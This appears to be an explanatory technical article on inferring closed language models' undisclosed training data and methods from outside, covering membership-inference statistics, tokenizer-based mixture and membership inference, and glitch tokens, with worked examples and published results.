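# Inferring undisclosed training data and post-training methods from black-box model behavior

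## What is hidden, what outsiders can see, and how an inference is judged

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. To train it, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the program and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Many of the best-known models are closed: the developer sells access to the model's answers but keeps the weights, the training text and most of the training method private.

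Outsiders have several reasons to want to know how a model was trained. Authors and newspapers want evidence that a company used their work without permission, and some have sued. Evaluators worry that a test's questions were already in a model's training data, which would inflate the model's score. Developers suspect rivals of training on their models' answers, and safety researchers want to know how a model learned to refuse certain requests. When the developer won't disclose this information, they have to infer it from the model's behavior.

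### How developers make a closed model, and what they leave out

Before training a model, the developer needs a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads and writes as a single unit. The tokenizer is built from its own body of text, in which an algorithm finds the most common strings of characters and assigns them tokens. Some developers of closed models publish the tokenizer, but they seldom say what text they used to build it.

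Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Companies disclose the least about this stage. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 items of information about their flagship models of May 2025. The average score on the five items about the properties of the data, such as its size and mix of languages, was 15%, and eight companies scored zero on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for everything that goes into building a model, including computing power. IBM earned all 34, so companies that disclose this little are choosing to. But even IBM did not disclose how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores.

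Newer documents add a little detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, puts the amount of text in the highest bracket, more than 10 trillion tokens. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It gives only categories for the sites OpenAI crawled, such as "region-specific portals", and lists none of the private datasets OpenAI obtained from third parties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives even less detail about the contents, describing them as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

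Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. It usually includes fine-tuning on examples, in which the developer trains the model on sample requests paired with good answers. People write some of these examples and other models write the rest, but developers typically don't disclose which people or which models. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, then mentions "specialized internal and third-party models" without naming any, so a reader cannot tell whether a competitor's model is among them.

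In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a program that checks an answer or a second model that imitates human preferences. Developers rarely publish the tasks or the graders. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about data and a paragraph on reinforcement learning that would apply to almost any reasoning model.

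Safety fine-tuning is post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or handle them as the developer wants. Companies are more willing to describe this stage, at least in outline. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies listed the kinds of safety measures they had added in post-training. Three published evidence of how well the measures worked, and none published enough for an outsider to reproduce the evaluation. The resulting behavior can also vary between users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals stricter for users it has flagged as high-risk, so two investigators could send the same question to the same weights and get different answers.

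The last layer applies when a customer uses the model and involves no training. The developer can place standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the customer's message, and can filter the model's inputs and outputs. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra filters. When one of these detects a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so an outsider who probes Fable 5 on that subject may end up with findings about Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt of its chat product, which leave the weights unchanged, largely fixed this.

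Users do not always know when such a layer is active. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would silently intervene against certain AI development work, affecting an estimated 0.03% of traffic. The company withdrew the policy after an outcry among researchers, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) recorded.

### What an outsider can observe

Outsiders can always see the text a model generates. Some developers also return token probabilities, which express how likely the model rated each token. Training on a passage tends to raise the probability of its tokens, often by too little to change what the model writes, so the probabilities can contain evidence of training that the text does not. If the tokenizer is public, outsiders can also see its whole vocabulary. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and depending on the product, the user sees all of it,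 a summary, or none of it.

A developer may also have released the weights of another model from the same family. Anyone can inspect that model directly, but applying the findings to the closed model requires assuming that the two share the relevant data or methods.

From here on, black-box access means the ability to send inputs to a model and read its text outputs, and nothing more. Gray-box access adds token probabilities or the tokenizer, but not the weights. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) makes much the same distinction. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) instead uses "gray-box" for an investigator who already holds part of the training data, and classes as black-box several tests that need token probabilities. A "black-box" result in the literature may therefore require more access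 than a chatbot's replies provide.

### Inference as a hypothesis test

The simplest question is whether a particular text was in the training data. Testing this is called membership inference, and a text is called a member if it was in the data and a non-member otherwise. The investigator computes a score, such as the average probability the model gives to the text's tokens, and asks whether that score would be surprising for a non-member.

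Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, make the question exact with an imagined coin. Suppose the developer has collected a dataset that includes the text, and flips a coin before training to decide whether to take the text out. The null hypothesis is that the model comes from the dataset without it. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. To get a verdict, the investigator sets a threshold and flags every text that scores beyond it. Two numbers describe the test at that threshold:

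- true positive rate = probability of a flag, if the text was in the training data
- false positive rate = probability of a flag, if it was not

A looser threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Researchers often summarize a test's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) object to such average measures because an accusation needs a test whose high-confidence positives are correct. They instead measure how many members a test identifies at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, and most earlier tests did badly by that standard.

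The results of Niu and colleagues support the objection. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, their test and a version of a rival test, SimMIA, had nearly the same AUC (0.663 and 0.657). But at a 5% false positive rate, their test caught 22.1% of members, while the rival caught 6.2%, hardly more than the 5% expected from flagging texts at random.

All of this assumes the investigator knows how the score behaves when the text was *not* in the training data. In a laboratory, the investigator can find out by training a small model many times without the text. But an investigator studying a commercial model has neither the dataset nor the money to retrain it. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models (2021)* describes the available substitutes. The investigator can score other texts on the same model, or train other models, called reference models, and score the same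 text on those.

Scoring comparison texts and using reference models can both mislead. Zhang and colleagues give an example of the first problem. Imagine a text so odd that, by chance, a model not trained on it still predicts it perfectly in half of training runs, while always predicting the comparison texts badly. The comparison texts suggest a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for the text in question is one half. Finding comparison texts that resemble the suspect one at all is a separate difficulty. Wu and Cao point out that reference models help only to the extent that they imitate the target model accurately.

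A publisher can make later training on its documents easier to test for by putting a canary, a unique random string, into each one before release. If the canary is a random nine-digit number, there are a billion possibilities, and the publisher ranks them all by the probability the model gives each. If the model never trained on the document, the real number is equally likely to land at any rank. The chance that it lands in the top *k* by luck is therefore at most *k* divided by a billion, so counting a place in the top thousand as evidence of training gives a false positive rate of no more than one in a million. This test requires no knowledge of the rest of the training data, but it can't be used for text that was already published without a canary.

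### What a flag is worth

Most people want to know how likely it is that a flagged text was in the training data. An accurate false positive rate is not enough to work this out, because it also depends on the prior, the share of candidate texts that were in the training data.

Averaged over three commercial models, the test of Niu and colleagues caught 42% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. Suppose someone runs a test this good on 1,000 texts, of which 100 were in the training data. It flags 42 of the 100. It also flags 45 of the other 900. Of 87 flagged texts, 42 are members:

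0.042 / (0.042 + 0.045) ≈ 48%

So even with a false positive rate of only 5%, the test's flags are wrong slightly more often than they are right. The table shows the same calculation for other priors and false positive rates, with the share of members caught held at 42%.

| False positive rate | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | 8% | 48% | 89% |
| 10% | 4% | 32% | 81% |
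| 20% | 2% | 19% | 68% |

Published evaluations usually correspond to the right-hand column. Niu and colleagues used 120 members and 120 non-members, a mix in which 89% of flags would be correct. An investigator with miscellaneous web pages cannot assume such an even mix. Partial disclosure helps in estimating the prior. OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source for GPT-6 Astra, so a page in that archive is more likely to have been used in training than a page outside it, though how much more likely depends on filtering that OpenAI does not describe in detail.

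Reading down a column shows how the result changes if the false positive rate is wrong. If the investigator believes it is 5% and it is really 10%, the 48% falls to 32%. An error of that size is easy to make. Five percent of 120 non-members is six texts, and a count that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to about 10%, even if the comparison texts were suitable.

One response is to directly control the share of flags that are wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control (2025)* describes a method that measures how closely each text's score fits the pattern of known non-members, then adjusts the verdicts across the whole batch. The investigator still depends just as much on a good sample of non-members.

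### Showing presence and showing absence

A single observation can be good evidence that something was in the training data. A canary ranked first among a billion alternatives is enough, and so, for most purposes, is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Such evidence may still establish something narrower or less exact than the accusation. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests frequently flag items that were never in the training data but closely resemble items that were. They concluded that a test can identify the group of similar items a model has memorized, but not reliably which item the developer used. This distinction could decide a lawsuit over a newspaper article that other sites have copied and rewritten.

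Showing that a text was not in the training data is much harder. In the example above, the test leaves 913 of the 1,000 texts unflagged, and 58 of those are members. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a text was in the training data from 10% to about 6%. At the 22.1% true positive rate measured on Claude Haiku 4.5, the probability falls only to about 8%, so the result is almost uninformative. A more sensitive test would lower the probability further, but the investigator would have to know its true positive rate on this model and this kind of text. Measuring that rate requires known members, which developers of closed models rarely identify. The training data may also contain a translation or summary that a test of the original wording would miss, or a run-time filter may block the output that would have revealed the text. The direct way to establish absence is to search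 the training data, which for a closed model requires the developer's cooperation.

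## What a tokenizer's vocabulary reveals about its training text

Developers of closed models often publish the tokenizer so that customers, who are charged by the token, can calculate what a request will cost. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among the closed models with public tokenizers. Because a simple, well-known procedure builds a tokenizer from text, an outsider can work backward from the tokenizer to estimate what the text contained.

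### How byte-pair encoding works

Most language models use a tokenizer built by an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. The algorithm first splits the text into words, then splits the words into bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. (An English letter takes one byte.) The bytes are the first tokens. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Count every pair of neighboring tokens within words.
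2. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs.
3. Add the new token to the vocabulary, and add the merge to the end of a list.

It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, which is often between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens.

The order of a tokenizer's merges depends on how often each string occurs in its training text. Suppose the text contains "the" five times, "then" twice and "hen" three times. The pair "h" and "e" occurs ten times, "t" and "h" seven times, and "e" and "n" five times, so the first merge creates "he". Now "t" and "he" occur together seven times and "he" and "n" five times, so the second merge creates "the". The third creates "hen" and the fourth "then". If the text contained "the" only once, the second merge would create "hen" instead.

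Some individual merges indicate what the training text contained. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair is very common in code but rare in prose, so the training text must have included a lot of code. The first 50 merges of an early Claude tokenizer include "self", a word that appears throughout Python programs.

Some developers publish a numbered vocabulary without the merge list. If the numbers follow the order in which the algorithm created the tokens, an investigator can still reconstruct each merge. An unordered vocabulary contains less information. Sawada and Goyal (2025) found in *Train It and Forget It* that a model can run nearly as well without the merge list, so a developer could withhold the list.

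### Estimating the mixture of languages and sources

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the merge order to estimate how much of the tokenizer's training text was English, French, code and so on. The investigator needs the merge list and a sample of text from each category. At every step, the pair that the algorithm merged must have been at least as frequent in the hidden text as every other pair, so each merge rules out any mixture in which another pair would have been more frequent.

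Take two categories, English and Python, with these invented counts per 1,000 bytes (real Python has far fewer semicolons):

| Pair | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| "th" | 10 | 2 |
| semicolon and line break | 1 | 8 |
| "in" | 6 | 3 |

Let *a* be the English share of the hidden text. The frequencies in the mixture are then:

- "th": 10*a* + 2(1 − *a*) = 2 + 8*a*
- semicolon and line break: *a* + 8(1 − *a*) = 8 − 7*a*
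- "in": 6*a* + 3(1 − *a*) = 3 + 3*a*

If the tokenizer merged "th" first, then 2 + 8*a* is at least 8 − 7*a*, so *a* is at least 0.4. ("th" must also beat "in", but that only requires *a* to be at least 0.2.) If it merged the semicolon and line break second, then 8 − 7*a* is at least 3 + 3*a*, so *a* is at most 0.5, assuming the first merge left the other counts unchanged. Together, these two merges imply that English made up between 40% and 50% of the text. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, which can narrow the range further.

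With *n* categories, the condition for each merge is

*a*₁*c*₁(merged pair) + … + *a*ₙ*c*ₙ(merged pair) ≥ *a*₁*c*₁(other pair) + … + *a*ₙ*c*ₙ(other pair)

where *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the unknown shares, which add up to one, and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the counts in the investigator's samples after applying all the earlier merges.

In practice the conditions usually contradict one another, because the samples are not the text the developer used. In the example, if the tokenizer had merged "in" first, the English share would have to be both at most 0.2 and at least 0.5. Hayase and colleagues therefore add slack variables to the left side of each condition. These are amounts, zero or larger, by which the condition may fail. They then use linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear conditions, to find the shares that need the least total slack. There are tens of billions of conditions,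 so they start with a few, check which others the solution violates, add those and solve again. This can take up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

### How accurate the estimates are

Hayase and colleagues first tested the method on tokenizers they had built themselves. They built 100 tokenizers, each from 10 gigabytes of text that mixed five languages in random proportions. The base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error in the estimated shares averaged about −7.3, compared with −1.4 for random guesses. These values correspond to typical errors of about 0.02 and 20 percentage points. A simpler method, which assigns each token to a language and counts the tokens, was off by about 9 points. Different kinds of English text were harder to separate because books and web pages share most of their vocabulary, but the typical error was just over 1 point.

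In these trials the investigators' samples came from the same source as the hidden text. When they built tokenizers from web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. Anyone studying a commercial tokenizer also has to work with samples from a different source, because the developer has not said which pages it used or how it filtered them. Leaving some languages out of the analysis also made the estimates worse, though they remained much better than guessing.

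Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to commercial tokenizers, using 116 categories. Their 2024 estimates describe models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Tokenizer | Code | Languages other than English | English books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 39% | 7% |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 30% | 48% | 9% |
| Claude (before Claude 3) | 58% | 4% | 17% |

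Meta built the Llama 3 tokenizer by copying the 100,000 merges of the GPT-3.5 tokenizer and adding 27,744 of its own. The estimates in the table cover only the added merges, and they suggest that Meta extended the tokenizer mainly to handle more languages.

The broad results fit what the developers had said. OpenAI had announced GPT-4o as more multilingual than its predecessors, and it had filtered the GPT-2 text to be English, which the method estimated at 99% of the total. The estimates for books are less convincing. OpenAI collected the GPT-2 text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and did not deliberately include books, yet the method classifies 15% of it as books. Hayase and colleagues suggest that the text contained more books than OpenAI realized. But the method divides English into only four categories, so it may also have counted well-edited web pages as books.

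A newer method estimates how common individual tokens were in the hidden text. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) observe that a token's frequency falls with its position in the vocabulary in much the same way for English, Japanese, code and encyclopedia articles. They fit several curves to text with known counts, then use a weighted average of the curves to estimate each token's share of the hidden text from its position. Adding up the shares of all the French tokens, for example, gives an estimate of French's share. In tests that included the published tokenizer of SmolLM, a small open model, the errors were as low as 3.00% of the true value for single tokens and 3.08% for categories. The method did worse when the known text covered only one subject area, such as code, with an average error of about 15%.

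### Testing whether a dataset was included

A website or a publisher's archive can leave traces in the vocabulary, even though it is usually too small to change the overall mixture. Tong and colleagues were the first to test for these traces. Outsiders cannot afford to retrain a large model without the suspect text, but they could build a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens in about a minute and a half. Tong and colleagues could therefore build dozens of reference tokenizers, some with the suspect text and some without.

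They took 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites in C4, a cleaned-up portion of Common Crawl, and treated each website as one dataset. They built a target tokenizer from a random half of the websites, then tried five ways of telling which websites were in that half. The table gives results for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the size of GPT-4o's.

| Test | Evidence that the website was included | AUC |
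|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | The target shares more distinctive tokens with reference tokenizers built with the website than with those built without it | 0.771 |
| Frequency estimation | The target has a rare token that occurs mostly on this website | 0.740 |
| Naive Bayes | The target's rare tokens are likely to include at least one from this website | 0.56–0.57 |
| Compression rate | The target splits the website's text into few tokens | 0.509 |
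| Merge similarity | The target's merge order resembles that of reference tokenizers built with the website | 0.495 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the vocabulary overlap test identified 34.6% of the websites included in the tokenizer's training text. If one in ten candidate websites had been included, about 79% of the websites it flagged would be correct identifications. The test worked better on large websites, with an AUC of 0.882 for those with 800 to 1,200 pages, and worse on tokenizers with smaller vocabularies, which have less room for rare strings. It still worked reasonably well (AUC 0.757) when the reference text came from a different collection than the target tokenizer's training text.

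Tong and colleagues also tried a canary, a made-up five-letter string that they inserted 40 times into a single document. Both of the leading tests identified every such document without error. A publisher could insert such a string too, but this would fail if the developer removed repeated strings before building the tokenizer.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare tokens matter. In their simplified model of byte-pair encoding, a string becomes a token if it occurs in the training text at least a certain number of times. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and a website contains a particular string 400 times. If the string occurs 5,000 times elsewhere in the text, it becomes a token whether or not the developer included the website, and if it occurs 100 times elsewhere, it does not become a token either way. If it occurs 700 times elsewhere,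 it becomes a token only if the developer included the website. The best evidence therefore comes from tokens that are rare in general but frequent on the suspect website.

Their test measures how much of the website's text consists of such tokens:

rare-token score = occurrences on the website of tokens that at most *K* reference tokenizers have ÷ all token occurrences on the website

Some websites use unusual words, so Jain and colleagues subtract each website's average score with reference tokenizers built without that website. They then combine the result with two other measures of rarity.

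On the same collection of websites, the new test raised the AUC from 0.771 to 0.875 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and from 0.693 to 0.750 for one of 80,000. It also needed only 8 to 20 reference tokenizers, instead of the 96 that Tong and colleagues used for vocabulary overlap. But accusing a developer of using a particular website requires a low false positive rate, and there the new test is only sometimes an improvement. At a false positive rate of 1%, with the largest vocabulary, it caught 36.8% of the websites, against 34.6% for vocabulary overlap. With the smallest, it caught 23.5%, against 26.8%.

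The simplified model also implies that the merge order adds almost no information once the investigator knows which tokens exist, and merge similarity indeed performed no better than chance. Mixture inference can still use the merge order successfully because it measures large categories. A language that makes up a tenth of the text changes the order of thousands of merges, while a single website hardly changes it.

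### Whether altering the tokenizer removes the evidence

An obvious defense is to delete rare tokens before publishing the tokenizer. Tong and colleagues deleted every token that occurred fewer than 64 times in the training text, which lowered the AUC of vocabulary overlap from 0.771 to 0.717. The tokenizer also needed slightly more tokens for the same text.

Jain and colleagues tested defenses against an investigator who knows about them and adjusts the test. After the same pruning, the adjusted test still had an AUC of 0.768. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 13% to 16% of the included websites across the pruned tokenizers, while vocabulary overlap detected 22% to 31%. Much heavier pruning, which deleted about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens, lowered the AUC to about 0.59.

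It is unclear from these figures exactly how much protection pruning gives, because the standard test was probably not as good as it could have been. With the smallest vocabulary, the standard test did worse on unpruned tokenizers (0.750) than the adjusted test did on pruned ones (about 0.82), and deleting tokens is very unlikely to have added evidence.

Jain and colleagues also tried deleting only the tokens that were distinctive of particular websites. This reduced the AUC of the unadjusted test from 0.822 to 0.548, close to chance. But the deletion also made text from included websites break into more tokens than before, and a test based on this effect reached an AUC of 0.694.

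Jain and colleagues found that adding randomness to the choice of merges made almost no difference. The AUC was about 0.71 at every level of randomness they tried, as expected if the evidence lies in which tokens exist. Limiting how much each website could contribute to the counts worked as a defense for a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens (AUC 0.523) but not for one of 200,000 (0.725). They did not test adding noise to the counts while the algorithm runs, so a better defense may exist.

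All these membership results come from tokenizers that the researchers built themselves from English web pages. Tong and colleagues could not measure the accuracy of their tests on commercial tokenizers because nobody outside the companies knows what text those tokenizers were trained on. Real vocabularies differ a great deal. Of those the researchers compared, the two most similar, DeepSeek-R1's and Llama 3's, shared only 38.5% of their combined tokens, counting the first 120,000 of each. Real tokenizers therefore contain distinctive tokens, but the overlap doesn't show how often a test based on those tokens would be wrong.

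### When the tokenizer and the model come from different text

The biggest limitation is that a developer can build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) therefore describes mixture inference as recovering the mixture "used at the tokenizer training stage".

A tokenizer's training text can differ widely from the data used to train the model. *TokSuite* (2025) trained fourteen models on the same multilingual collection, 40% of it English, and gave each model a different tokenizer. Inferring the data mixture from those tokenizers would give different answers for models trained on the same mixture.

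Many developers borrow a tokenizer. ChatGLM, a Chinese model, uses one from OpenAI. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) concludes that Llama 3's tokenizer extends OpenAI's, and *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports that TituLLM, a model for Bengali, keeps Llama 3's merges. Someone looking for traces of a website in the early part of TituLLM's vocabulary would therefore be investigating text that OpenAI used for GPT-3.5. The 2026 paper also found nine tokenizers that split more than a thousand test sentences in each of five languages exactly as another tokenizer did. Copying on this scale is easy to detect, so an investigator should compare a tokenizer with older ones before drawing conclusions from it.

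Developers also reuse their own tokenizers. OpenAI used the GPT-2 tokenizer for GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 tokenizer for GPT-4. A reused tokenizer contains no trace of text the developer collected after building it.

Even a new tokenizer can misrepresent the model's data. Meta reported that about 82% of the training data for its first LLaMA model came from web crawls and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues' estimates from the tokenizer were 11% English web text and 23% books. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture, with more books because books use more standard vocabulary. Tong and colleagues, however, list the LLaMA tokenizer as built from the model's pretraining data. Both could be right if Meta sampled that data in different proportions for the tokenizer. In that case, evidence that a website was in the tokenizer's text would also be evidence that it was in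 the model's, but the estimated percentages would not apply to the model's data.

One way to check is to estimate the training mixture from text the model writes. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only black-box access. The researchers give a model neutral prompts and use a classifier to sort its output into categories. They measure how often the classifier confuses one category with another on text of known origin, then correct the totals for those mistakes. They tested the method on open models whose developers had documented the training data. With six broad categories, the estimated and true mixtures overlapped by 94% to 95% for three models and 79% for a fourth. The overlap fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 categories, and to 30% with 87 programming languages.

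The method assumes that a model's output covers subjects in roughly the same proportions as its training data, but post-training can change those proportions. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) reduces the influence of the prompt by giving the model only the marker that begins a document and letting it generate text freely. Across the models tested, the share of web-style text in the output correlated strongly with its share of the training data (0.92). Chat products rarely let users start a model this way, so the check is easiest to run on open models.

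## What glitch tokens reveal about a model's training data

When a tokenizer and a model are trained on different text, some strings become tokens because they are common in the tokenizer's text, but they are almost absent from the model's training data. Researchers call these glitch tokens because models handle them strangely. For example, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word for "people".

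Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described glitch tokens in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, named after a Reddit username that was a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many of the 141 glitch tokens they identified never occur in nine billion tokens of OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training text, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

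### How a token ends up under-trained

A model receives each token as a number, or ID, rather than as letters, and uses it to look up a row of weights called the embedding. The row starts out random and gains meaning as training adjusts it when the token occurs. If the token never occurs, the row stays meaningless, and the model can't repeat, spell or translate the string because nothing else in the input indicates its letters.

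Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp* that borrowed tokenizers are a common cause of glitch tokens. The developers of GPT-NeoX, an open model, built its tokenizer from the same text collection they used to train the model, and only 10 of its tokens were clearly under-trained. OLMo, another open model, uses that tokenizer with different training text and has more than 170 such tokens.

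A single document can also create a token if it repeats a string often enough. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens of StarCoder2, an open code model, to one document that repeats Latin filler text to illustrate long variable names.

Other glitch tokens are leftovers from the merging process. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome" because the algorithm created it as a step toward "TheNitromeFan", a username. The tokenizer encodes the full name with the longer token, so the name can appear thousands of times in the training text without the shorter token ever being used. An investigator who finds an under-trained token should therefore check for longer tokens that contain it before concluding that the string was missing from the training text.

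A model's failure to spell a token is even weaker evidence that the token was absent from its training data. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. The models failed at least one task on 11.9% to 19.5% of tokens. Land and Bartolo, who used a stricter test, typically found severe under-training in only 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Failures also seem to depend on the model's ability, since the smaller Llama 3.1 model failed on 22,026 tokens and a larger one with the same vocabulary failed on 15,878.

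Tang and colleagues then gave the models the same text as a different sequence of tokens, which fixed 85% of the failures on average. In one example, a model described "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts. Given "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons. The model had learned about the library but had not learned to connect it with the single token.

### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

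With access to the weights, an investigator can look for under-trained tokens directly. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. Tokens that occur in the text receive updates that counteract the shrinking, while the rows of absent tokens shrink toward zero or stay at their small starting values. Land and Bartolo therefore rank tokens by the norm of the row, a measure of its size:

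norm = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²)

where *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the numbers in the row. Some models use the same rows to read tokens and to predict them. In those models every row changes at each step, and the rows of absent tokens all move in a similar direction. For these, Land and Bartolo measure how closely a row points in the same direction as the rows of tokens known to be unused.

They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. OLMo's training data is public, so they could compare the rankings with how often each token occurred in it. The two correlated strongly across the whole range of frequencies. Running the repetition test on the full vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the most suspicious 2%.

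Such weights are easy to misread. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analyzed the main directions in the output weights of Gemma 2, an open Google model, and found a tight cluster of words containing the long s, a letter that went out of use around 1800. Miyashita concluded that Google had trained the model on a large amount of old printed text. But Land and Bartolo had found many long-s tokens among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models, and they expect under-trained tokens to cluster in the output weights. Old books may therefore have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model.

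Land and Bartolo tested closed models by asking them to repeat suspicious tokens from open models with the same tokenizer. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of these. One of Mistral's closed models could not repeat strings that were under-trained in Llama 2, which is consistent with a leak suggesting that Mistral had built it from Llama 2. A shared weakness is good evidence of a shared tokenizer, but weaker evidence of shared training data.

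### Polluted Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o and kept it for GPT-5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined its Chinese tokens in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Of the more than 1,600 tokens with over two Chinese characters, their panel labeled 773 (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 related to gambling and 219 to pornography. The other 95 are a mixed group that includes ordinary phrases such as "watch online". GPT-4's older vocabulary contains no polluted tokens.

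GPT-4o correctly repeated 54.2% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens. It could explain 43.7% of the polluted tokens and 88.0% of the normal ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose tokenizer splits the polluted phrases into smaller pieces, repeated all of them.

GPT-4o may fail on these phrases even if OpenAI did not remove them before training the model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o saw the phrases in long lists of spam during pretraining, so it learned that they go together but not what they mean, and that post-training then left them out. This would explain why GPT-4o often answers one polluted token with another. To illustrate this kind of spam, they cite a Chinese news site in mC4, an open collection of web pages, with one gambling phrase repeated 67 times at the top and bottom of its text.

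They also estimated how common the phrases were from their positions in the vocabulary, as Zhang, Ren and colleagues later did. The 2025 method relies on Zipf's law, which holds that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It treats the token's ID as the rank and fits a curve to collections with known counts:

frequency ≈ *C* × (token ID)ᵇ

where *C* and *b* come from the fit and *b* is negative. For the Chinese part of mC4, the method estimated that 3.13% of the text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%, so the estimate was almost half as high again as it should have been.

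Their best-known result concerns a Japanese adult performer whose name is a single token. The curve put the name at 0.000085% of GPT-4o's Chinese text. By their figures, the name makes up about 0.017% of the text on pages that mention it, so they estimated the share of such pages as

0.000085% ÷ 0.017% ≈ 0.5%

To check their estimate, Zhang and colleagues mixed these pages into the Pile, an open and mostly English collection, at a rate of 0.5% and built a tokenizer from the result. The name received ID 181,497, close to its ID of 185,946 in OpenAI's vocabulary. But the original estimate was a share of the *Chinese* text, so the check tested a different quantity. They acknowledge that they have no ground truth for GPT-4o. Even a correct figure would describe only the text used to build the tokenizer.

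The paper also reports that the name appears 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". But the two tokens have nearly the same ID, so the curve gives them nearly the same frequency. Most of the difference seems to come from the formula, which weights each token by its length, five characters for the name and two for the greeting.

### Using gpt-oss to probe GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of models that use the same tokenizer as GPT-5. The next month a researcher used them to find tokens worth testing on GPT-5, whose weights are not public.

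The researcher first calculated the norm of every token's embedding in gpt-oss. About 936 tokens had norms near 2, while the highest norms were above 200. The low-norm tokens were almost all reserved tokens and single bytes, which probably never appeared in the training data. The high-norm tokens included common English words and, unexpectedly, Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. By Land and Bartolo's reasoning, such phrases should have had low norms if they were rare in training, and the researcher did not find an explanation for their high norms.

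The next step was to ask GPT-5, through its API, to translate each of the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms into English and name its language. Two smaller versions of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models were given the same task, and each model was tested four times on each token. In the published results, GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 tokens and wrong all four times on 19. Anthropic's Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases themselves were not too hard to translate.

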